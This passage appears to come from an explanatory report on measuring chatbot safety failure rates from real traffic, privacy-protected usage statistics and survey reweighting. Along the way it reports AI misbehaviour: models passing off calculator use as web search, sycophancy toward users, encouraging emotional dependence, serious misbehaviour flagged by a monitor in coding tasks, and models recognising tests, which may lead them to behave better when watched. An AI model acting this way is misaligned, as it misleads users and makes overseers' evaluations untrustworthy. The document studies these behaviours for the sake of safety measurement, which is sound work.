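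Two of the misses would worry a safety team. The forecast for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependency, was 10.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 32.1. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, since it would rarely move a forecast from a sample of 200,000 by more than about 5 per 100,000. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

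To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. OpenAI had run the simulation through different software from the live product, a problem it has since addressed, and tools such as web search are hard to reproduce. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×, so outdated prefixes can't account for all of the threefold error on emotional reliance.

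The method cannot measure very rare failures because a sample may not contain any. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at exactly that rate, and a simulation with a million prefixes would have only about a 10% chance of including one that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, much as Pinterest does with posts.

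The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but that is only one fairly common fault, and the check was made in hindsight. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new fault that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, if the audit detects every fault that appears at least ten times.

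### Tests drawn from the hardest conversations

OpenAI publishes the results of Challenging Prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. There it calls the test set Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced the set because models had scored almost perfectly on its earlier tests. "Production" describes where the cases came from, not how common they are, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

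Williams and colleagues give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, which shows how far apart they are.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | about 350 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | none |

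The ratio varies about twentyfold among the first four categories alone, so a developer can't recover the real rate by dividing by a single number. In the last category, the model passed every difficult prompt but still failed about 11 times in every 100,000 real replies, compared with forecasts of 0.7 from the line fitted to earlier models and 12.0 from the simulation.

The measured improvement between models can also differ between the two populations. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long conversations about mental health with simulated adversarial users. About 18% of GPT-5.5's messages were unsafe, against 0.9% of Sol's, a twentyfold improvement. In replayed ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI forecast that unsafe replies in the mental health category would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The graders may have applied different standards, but the likelier explanation is that Sol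 improved most in situations that few users reach. The twentyfold figure is still useful because those situations may be the most dangerous ones, but it doesn't measure the improvement that an average user will see.

Building a test set from old failures also biases comparisons in favour of new models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a different random 1% of conversations. On a test set made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one only 1% of the time, although users would notice no difference. The real bias is smaller, because models share many weaknesses and an old model won't necessarily repeat a failure when it answers again.

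### The populations behind recent system cards

The GPT-5.6 card reports Production Benchmarks alongside a forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use, which OpenAI made by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI estimates, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate the harassment policy, and that forbidden sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so ten categories with no real change would produce one false alarm on average.

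OpenAI reports a median simulation error of 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. It got these figures by replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5, so they measure how realistic the simulation is, not how accurate the forecasts for Sol were. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation too much to check them fairly, so that release lacks the check that makes the method credible.

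For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, such as "instant", to capture the vast majority of use. Choosing these settings is also a way of choosing the population. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts only on Thinking models, so their validation study provides less support for tests run at these settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) relies mostly on selected cases. Besides Production Benchmarks, it includes tests for users under 18 that use some of the most challenging examples from real traffic, and a test of factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of the tests for teenagers, but OpenAI says that neither these scores nor the other results estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

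The card's safety and alignment sections include a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic. In the simulation, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about risk inside the company, since outside users differ from its employees.

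That simulation also raises a doubt about an attraction of replayed traffic in general, which is that models rarely recognise real conversations as tests. In the original study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, against nearly 100% for conventional test sets. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low even if the population is right. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion.

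Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises the model's results on the company's standard safety evaluations, which cover harmful requests, benign requests on sensitive topics and user wellbeing. Anthropic found that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The model handled these requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions. People who use the model through another company's product may not get those instructions, so a failure rate for one group of users may not apply to the other.

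### Finding where Claude flatters its users

Anthropic has also used ordinary traffic to decide what to fix. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then checked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise.

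Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from being counted more than once, but it doesn't give all users an equal chance of inclusion. If the company samples a fraction f of conversations, a user with n conversations enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which rises with n. The weight given to each user therefore lies between what they would get from counting users and from counting conversations.

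Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was higher for spirituality (38%) than for relationships (25%), but Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and 12% × 25% is 3%, a third of the overall 9%. Spirituality must have made up less than 8%, or it would have contributed more. In a test suite with equal numbers of cases for each topic, spirituality would have produced the most sycophantic responses.

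Anthropic then looked for the reasons and found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback is therefore a plausible cause, but it can explain only a little of the difference between topics. An extra 6% of conversations with pushback, each 9 percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point. Something else must account for most of the gap, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

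The company used the patterns it found to write synthetic relationship conversations and trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on them. It measured the effect on a different population, made up of real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. The company had the new models continue these conversations. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate also fell across the other topics.

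The 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations may not have halved. The tested conversations came from people who chose to press a feedback button, and Anthropic selected those conversations because earlier models had failed in them. If Opus 4.6 was one of those models, the comparison also favours its successor. Anthropic does not claim that the training caused the change, since much else differed between the two models. Grading a second random sample in the same way would show whether ordinary users now meet less flattery. The grader's judgements could also be checked on a random sample, because Anthropic's staff verified them by hand only on a small set of conversations shared as feedback.

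### What a conversation prefix keeps and loses

If someone mentions an eating disorder in the second message of a conversation and asks about fasting in the ninth, the prefix given to the candidate model includes both messages. It also keeps the typing errors, changes of subject and half-explained requests that invented test prompts tend to lack.

The older model's replies in a prefix can influence the new model. Anthropic relies on this effect in its stress tests. Claude tends to stay consistent with earlier replies in a conversation, as if it had written them, so a conversation that begins with flattery is harder to correct. The same effect is an unintended feature of Deployment Simulation, and it could shift forecasts towards the old model's behaviour.

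The new model also writes only one reply, so the simulation never shows how the user would have responded to it. The simulation can therefore miss effects that build up over a conversation, even though prefixes come from every stage, including the fortieth message. For example, a lonely user might come to depend on a new model over an evening because each of its replies is slightly warmer. In the simulation, that model would write only one reply, after an evening of more distant replies from its predecessor. The low forecast for emotional reliance is consistent with this explanation, although the faulty environment was at least partly to blame.

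Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the limit had little effect on their forecasts for the releases they studied. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Their comparison of prefixes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which includes any effect of the older model's replies, also produced no error above about 2.5×. But those two models were closely related, and a model that led users into quite different conversations could produce larger errors. Simulating several turns would then require a simulated user, whose behaviour the developer would have to invent.

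Saved memories and settings are a bigger gap for a personalised chatbot. Williams and colleagues describe the environment only as "production-like" and do not say whether the candidate model received the memories and custom instructions that were active when the user wrote the message. If the simulation leaves out memories, the user from the earlier example who had been treated for anorexia looks like any other dieter in a new conversation.

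Comparing simulated and real rates might not expose the omission of saved memories. Suppose the failure rate is 5 per 100,000 replies for most messages, but 50 per 100,000 for the 2% in which a saved memory makes the request dangerous. The real rate is then 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 50 = 5.9 per 100,000, while a simulation without memories gives 5.0. That is an error of about 1.2×, the same as the median error OpenAI reports for a simulation it considers mostly consistent with chance. For the messages made dangerous by a memory, the forecast would be a tenth of the real rate.

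OpenAI's work on coding agents suggests that a developer can restore much more than the text of a conversation. To simulate Codex sessions, OpenAI rebuilt the code as it stood when the employee made the request, including files not yet saved to the project's history. It also gave a second model records of earlier tool results so that it could imitate the tools. With these aids, a judge could tell real sessions from simulated ones no better than chance. Without them, it picked the real one almost nine times in ten. Saved memories are much smaller than a codebase and should be easier to restore, provided the company keeps dated copies. But the Codex study could use only tasks for which OpenAI still had the full code. If a chatbot company tested only on users whose past memories it could recover, it would exclude everyone who had since deleted theirs.

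## What do privacy protections hide about the users?

OpenAI could replay 1.3 million conversations because it holds them. People outside a chatbot company, and usually most of its staff, know the users only through statistics that the company has processed to protect privacy. The company has two main ways to produce these statistics without anyone reading the chats. It can have an AI model sort the conversations into groups and describe each group, with safeguards to keep private details out of the descriptions. Or it can add random noise to its results, which mathematically limits what they reveal about any single record. Both methods hide some groups of users, often the ones that safety testers most need to find.

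### Clio: describing groups of conversations

Anthropic takes the first approach with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of the process.

Suppose a user who is recovering from anorexia asks Claude how to fast safely. In Clio, a Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Its answer might be "get advice on fasting while recovering from an eating disorder". A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and an algorithm groups the conversations whose numbers are close. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description,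 again without private details. Finally, a model rates the descriptions for privacy and removes any group whose description contains private information.

An analyst sees only the surviving descriptions and the size of each group. If hundreds of people asked about eating disorders, the analyst may see a group on that topic. If only a few did, the algorithm may put their questions in a large group about dieting, or Clio may discard their small group.

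To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set covering 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. This is accurate enough to estimate the shares of broad topics, but a few misclassified conversations can badly distort the share of a rare one, as with OpenAI's figures on mental distress.

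In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the model's answers and none of the final descriptions.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that a pattern is absent. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum group size and the final audit, and they can trace results to individual accounts. In one investigation they found several accounts reselling access to Claude, a pattern that a required minimum number of accounts might have hidden. A few authorised employees can therefore define the population in more detail than anyone who reads Anthropic's published statistics.

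### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's safeguards depend on AI models following instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much protection they give. Differential privacy starts from a definition instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, apply it to chatbot conversations. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a partly random process that turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

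Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. The number ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 2, the probability can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. If we ignore δ, results published at ε = 2 could raise that to 45% at most. This limit holds whatever else the employer knows and however well any AI model behaves.

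### Urania: discovering groups through noise

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with this guarantee. Urania also converts conversations into lists of numbers, but it uses a noisy algorithm to find the centre of each group. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small. For each of several conversations in a group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

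Each stage that processes the data uses up part of the privacy allowance, so the ε values add up. Liu and colleagues ran Urania at several settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the results with those of a simplified Clio.

| Setting | Total ε, including the choice of keywords | Clio's topics that Urania preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
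| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy level to about 300 at the highest. Even the step from very low to low privacy removed 11% of the groups and 36% of the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which from their evaluation. This is worse for safety testing than a uniform loss of detail, because chatbots may fail more often on the missing topics than on the rest.

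This is hard to detect from the descriptions. AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, but when they rated the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Noise can also make an empty group appear large enough to describe. Urania then describes it with random keywords, and a developer could end up writing tests for users who do not exist.

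### How much noise is in OpenAI Signals?

OpenAI Signals, a set of public statistics drawn from 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month, also uses differential privacy. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists the current release as version 3.0, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* now covers messages up to September 2026. The calculation below uses the settings from version 1.0, which may have changed since.

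OpenAI sets ε at 2 for each message. One message can affect at most 21 of the breakdowns that OpenAI calculates, and it can add at most 1.5 to a count in each. The greatest effect of one message on all the counts together, known as the sensitivity, is therefore

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87.

OpenAI adds a random number to each count, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To keep the guarantee, σ must be large enough that

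Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. OpenAI sets δ at 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period.

Sampling provides some protection of its own, because an outsider cannot tell whether a given message is in the sample. If OpenAI samples a share s of all messages, it can put weaker values into the formula,

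ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s,

and still guarantee ε = 2 across all the messages.

OpenAI does not publish s or σ, so an outsider has to assume a volume of traffic. If 800 million people each sent ten messages a week, the monthly total would be about 34 billion, and OpenAI would be sampling about 1 message in 340,000. That makes ε′ about 14.6 and δ′ 1/100,000. The table gives the resulting errors for a group with 50 messages in the sample.

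| Source of error | Standard deviation, in messages | Share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Noise without the correction for sampling | 21 | 43% |
| Noise with the correction | 2.5 | 5% |
| Ordinary sampling error | 7 | 14% |

The corrected figure is not very sensitive to the assumed traffic. It would be 3.8 if OpenAI sampled 1 message in 1,000 and 2.4 if it sampled 1 in a million. (The uncorrected figure would be about 14 if N meant only the 100,000 sampled messages.)

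With the correction, privacy noise is a minor problem. Noise and sampling error together give a standard deviation of about 7.5 messages, barely more than sampling error alone. Noise exceeds sampling error only for groups with fewer than about 6 messages in the sample, compared with about 460 without the correction.

Fifty messages are 0.05% of the sample, which is also the share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimated to show signs of suicidal thoughts or planning. Signals would not reveal such a group even without noise, because its seven broad topics include "Self-expression" and "Practical Guidance" but nothing about suicide. OpenAI also rounds each share to three decimal places, so a share of 0.0005 would appear as either 0.000 or 0.001.

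Signals loses far less to noise than Urania, partly because it counts messages in categories that OpenAI chose beforehand, whereas Urania has to discover its groups. Differential privacy can therefore work well for estimating the shares of groups a developer already has in mind, but it is much less helpful for finding groups nobody thought of.

### Protecting a message or protecting a person

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation and the Signals guarantee covers one message. People who contribute more get less protection, because each contribution multiplies how far the results can shift the odds. In the worst case, results at ε = 2 could raise the employer's 10% suspicion to 45% if the person had sent one message, 86% if they had sent two and 98% if they had sent three. In Signals, at the traffic assumed above, someone who sends 100 messages a month has only about a 1 in 3,400 chance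 of having any of them sampled that month. But the formal guarantee does not protect the fact that somebody used the chatbot for months to talk about an illness.

Protecting a whole person requires limiting how much each person can contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) enforces a limit by adding up each user's records and scaling the total down if it exceeds a fixed amount. Razeghi tested this version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not chatbot conversations. The noise needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to the limit, so letting each person contribute ten messages takes ten times as much noise as letting each contribute one.

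A limit on messages per person also changes the population. In the earlier invented example of light and heavy users, a limit of 10 would give everyone the same weight and lower the failure rate from 4.4 to 1.4 per 10,000 without any change in the chatbot. A company that uses such a limit should say so, since readers might otherwise mistake the result for a rate per message.

### What outside researchers received from Anthropic

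In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies by external researchers of an AI company's own usage data. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab and the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied claude.ai, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

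The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but they never saw a conversation. They received descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group, and Anthropic has since published both. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say in their findings.

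The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A tester could therefore define strata by stakes as well as by topic. But the categories come from Claude's judgement, which the researchers could not check against the conversations.

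Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a serious limitation. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and does not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one, and the resulting groups will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

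Anthropic's staff also reviewed the descriptions before sharing them and altered or removed some. Those descriptions covered between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. Anthropic kept most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore know less about the users who are best at making the chatbot fail.

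### Can Clio's safeguards be trusted?

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an outsider could extract private information from Clio's descriptions. They ran their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, on 1,000 WildChat conversations and added 100 synthetic medical conversations, one at a time, as targets. The simulated attacker tried to find out which disease the person in the target conversation had. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could insert conversations into the data.

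When Clio ran on Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17% of the targets, but every answer was correct. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease for 22% of all targets, but the attacker could not tell which guesses were right.

Larger datasets offered more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each. Clio's privacy audit flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. It often gave them the top score because they contained no names or addresses.

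Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to test the privacy of the pilot's data. They had two weeks, the descriptions Anthropic planned to publish, and $1,000 of Claude credit. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit does not rule out their attack, because the attacker in the audit is an outsider who works only from published results, whereas theirs also inserts conversations. Anthropic considered this kind of attack but judged it impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and the inserted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic and then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that external researchers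 and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send conversations to Claude on a very large scale.

The two tests are compatible. The audit is good evidence that the published descriptions do not expose people to a skilled reader, while the attack shows that Clio's safeguards can fail against someone who manipulates the data. Anthropic is probably right that targeting a particular person would be difficult, partly because that person's conversation would also have to be in the random sample. But the protection then comes largely from the size of the traffic and the secrecy of the dates, and a formal guarantee relies on neither. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, they got between 15% and 51% of answers right, compared with 100% for Clio.

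### Which users disappear

Privacy protections hide small groups first. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a study of 250,000 conversations, that minimum would hide any group that makes up less than 0.02% of the total. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied to Claude's conversations, the sample would contain 25 of these conversations, and Clio would either discard them or merge them into a more common group. A higher minimum would protect users better but hide more small groups.

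Privacy protections hide rare combinations of traits even when each trait is common. Suppose that 15% of conversations come from teenagers, 5% are in Portuguese and 1% are about dieting, and that these traits are independent. A sample of 250,000 conversations would include 37,500 with teenagers, 12,500 in Portuguese and 2,500 about dieting, but only about 19 with all three traits. Anthropic suppresses any overlap between groups that is smaller than its minimum. Signals has tables of age by topic and of topic by US state, but none that combines age, topic and state. OpenAI also shows data for areas such as US states only where the data meet its privacy thresholds.

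The available data do not link a person's messages over time. Each of Anthropic's studies uses a new random sample from its own period, which helps protect users, and the company has not yet supported research that follows people over time. The Signals tables count messages, so they do not show which ones came from the same person. Researchers may not be able to follow groups from one study to the next either. Razeghi points out that when an algorithm finds groups separately in each dataset, the groups need not correspond.

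These losses matter most to outsiders who want to check a company's claims. The company can still sample the underlying conversations and, if it has kept the links, study users' histories. It could help outsiders by publishing the suppressed groups' total share of the population. If tests reach visible groups that make up 70% of the population, and suppressed groups make up another 5%, coverage is between 70% and 75%. That total would reveal little about any individual, but the company would have to make sure readers could not use it to work out a single small group's share by subtraction. In Anthropic's example of this danger, a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the last one must be "high".

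### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to truly anonymous statistics. Anthropic judges its published data by three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. Under these criteria, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to information about the same person elsewhere, or draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

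Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and some other traits unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age and language are not on that list, although a company still needs a legal basis to use them. Companies can therefore group users more easily by age or language than by eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, which may matter much more for safety.

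The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems use these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Because the exception covers only high-risk systems, it excludes most everyday chatbots. Measuring how many users have a particular illness also does not necessarily count as detecting bias.

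The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 10. The Commission's original proposal for it also sought to extend this permission to other AI systems and models, so a company should check the amended text before relying on the permission. Without such a permission or users' explicit consent, a developer may be unable to find out whether its sample underrepresents people with a sensitive trait.

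## Can reweighting correct a skewed sample of users?

A developer whose sample contains too few older people can reweight it by counting each of them more heavily. This works when the developer has recorded the traits that make the sample unrepresentative and knows how common those traits are in the population. Reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits, and it usually makes the estimate less precise.

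### Weights from the chance of selection

A company that samples from its own logs can record each case's chance of selection and divide by it, as Pinterest does with posts. Under a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, a case selected with probability πᵢ gets the weight 1/πᵢ. Let yᵢ be 1 if the chatbot failed in case i and 0 if it did not. Then

Estimated number of failures = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

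Estimated failure rate = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

Companies use these inverse-probability weights when they deliberately oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. The company reviews 1 in 10 of the flagged conversations and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, and finds 50 failures among the 1,000 flagged conversations it reviews and one among the 990 unflagged ones. The raw failure rate is 51/1,990, or 2.6%. The weighted total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,500 failures, or 0.15% of all conversations. Two thirds of that total comes from the single unflagged failure, without which the estimate would have been 0.05%.

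In Pinterest's system, the classifier's risk score affects a post's chance of being selected but not how the post is judged. Dobi and colleagues explain that a worse classifier therefore widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. Pinterest also gives posts with no risk score a substitute value, such as the day's median, so that new posts can still be selected.

### Weights from known shares

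Often nobody knows each user's chance of being in the sample, because users decide whether to share their data. The company may still know what share of its users belongs to each group, or stratum. Post-stratification uses these shares to give each sampled user in stratum s the weight P_s/S_s, where P_s is the stratum's share of the population and S_s is its share of the sample.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 simulated users, each modelled on a real account. Most of the accounts belong to people under 35, although half of the chatbot's users are older.

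| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Users tested | 800 | 200 |
| Users with a failure | 8 | 6 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 3% |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The raw failure rate is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. The weighted rate is (8 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/1,000, or 2.0%. The difference between the two is

Σ (P_s − S_s) · r_s = −0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 0.6 percentage points.

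Weighting therefore changes the estimated failure rate only if the groups' shares of the sample differ from their shares of the user population and the groups fail at different rates. If both age groups had failed at 1.4%, the weighted estimate would also have been 1.4%.

Strata can also be groups of questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a test that rewrites benchmark questions in different people's writing styles. Some rewrites fail, and the failure rate varies with a question's difficulty, so the remaining questions may be easier on average than the original set. Grouping the questions by difficulty and weighting each group by its original share of the benchmark corrects for this.

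### Raking, when only separate totals are known

Post-stratification by age and language requires knowing the share of users in each combination of the two. A company that knows only the separate totals for age and for language can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match.

Suppose half of the users are under 35 and 40% write in English, but the company doesn't know how many older users write in other languages. It first scales the two age groups in its sample to 500 each. English writers then count as 688 people instead of the 400 they should, so it scales them down and everyone else up. This changes the age groups to 542 and 458, so the company adjusts them again. As it repeats the two steps, the weights soon stop changing.

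| Group | People in the sample | Count after raking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, English | 500 | 165 | 0.33 |
| Under 35, other languages | 300 | 335 | 1.12 |
| 35 and over, English | 150 | 235 | 1.57 |
| 35 and over, other languages | 50 | 265 | 5.30 |

Based on the separate totals for age and language, older people who write in other languages could make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of users. Raking gives 26.5% because it assumes that age and language are related in the population as they are in the sample (it preserves their odds ratio). If the chatbot fails unusually often with this group, the overall failure rate depends heavily on that assumption.

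### Multilevel regression, when groups are small

Six age bands, 20 countries and two kinds of history make 240 cells. A sample of 1,000 users would put about four people in each, and a single failure would give a cell a rate of 25%. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with such thin cells in two steps. The developer first fits a model to all the users together, for example

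log-odds of failure in cell c = α + age effect + country effect + history effect.

The model treats the effects for different countries as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread from the data. This pulls the estimate for a country with few users towards the average, while a country with many users keeps an estimate close to its own data. The developer then puts the predicted rates into the usual weighted sum:

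R = Σ p(c) · r̂(c).

A simplified formula shows the size of the pull. If a cell has n users and an observed failure rate r, and the rate predicted from the rest of the data is m, the estimate is roughly (n·r + k·m)/(n + k), where k is larger when cells tend to resemble each other. With k = 100 and m = 2%, the estimate is 2.9% for one failure among four users and 20.4% for 100 failures among 400 users, though the observed rate is 25% in both cases.

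Political scientists developed MRP for much the same problem. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a well-known example from Kastellec, Lax and Phillips, who pooled five national polls from 2004 on same-sex marriage and used census data to estimate opinion in each American state. For comparison, the paper also reports raking weights for California, calculated after dropping or merging combinations of traits that made up less than 5% of either the survey or the population. A chatbot developer who followed that rule would lose many of the combinations that matter most for safety.

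MRP keeps these combinations but can underestimate how much they differ from other users. If the chatbot really failed with a quarter of the people in a four-person cell, the model would still estimate the rate at about 3%. The developer can add a term for that combination, but four people provide little evidence for estimating it.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more on fewer people. In the example with two age groups, one more failure would raise the weighted rate by 0.06 percentage points if the user was young and by 0.25 if the user was older. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

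n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The raked weights for age and language would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 users to about 454. The loss is proportionally smaller in a well-designed survey. The Pew Research Center rakes its American panel to benchmarks for age, education, region, party and several other traits. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) calculates that one Pew survey of 5,410 respondents had an effective sample size of 3,993.

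Kish's formula assumes that results are about equally variable in every group. In the age example, failures are more common among the people with larger weights, so 640 overstates the effective sample size. The standard error of the weighted rate is 0.63 percentage points, about what 500 equally weighted users would give, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 3.2%. With fewer than about 700 users in the same proportions, the extra noise from weighting would outweigh the bias it removes, and the raw rate would tend to be closer to the truth (by mean squared error).

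Pinterest's dashboards show the effective sample size next to the share of violating posts in the sample and the width of the interval. A chatbot developer could easily do the same, so that readers could tell whether a weighted rate depended on a few people with very large weights.

### What the weights assume

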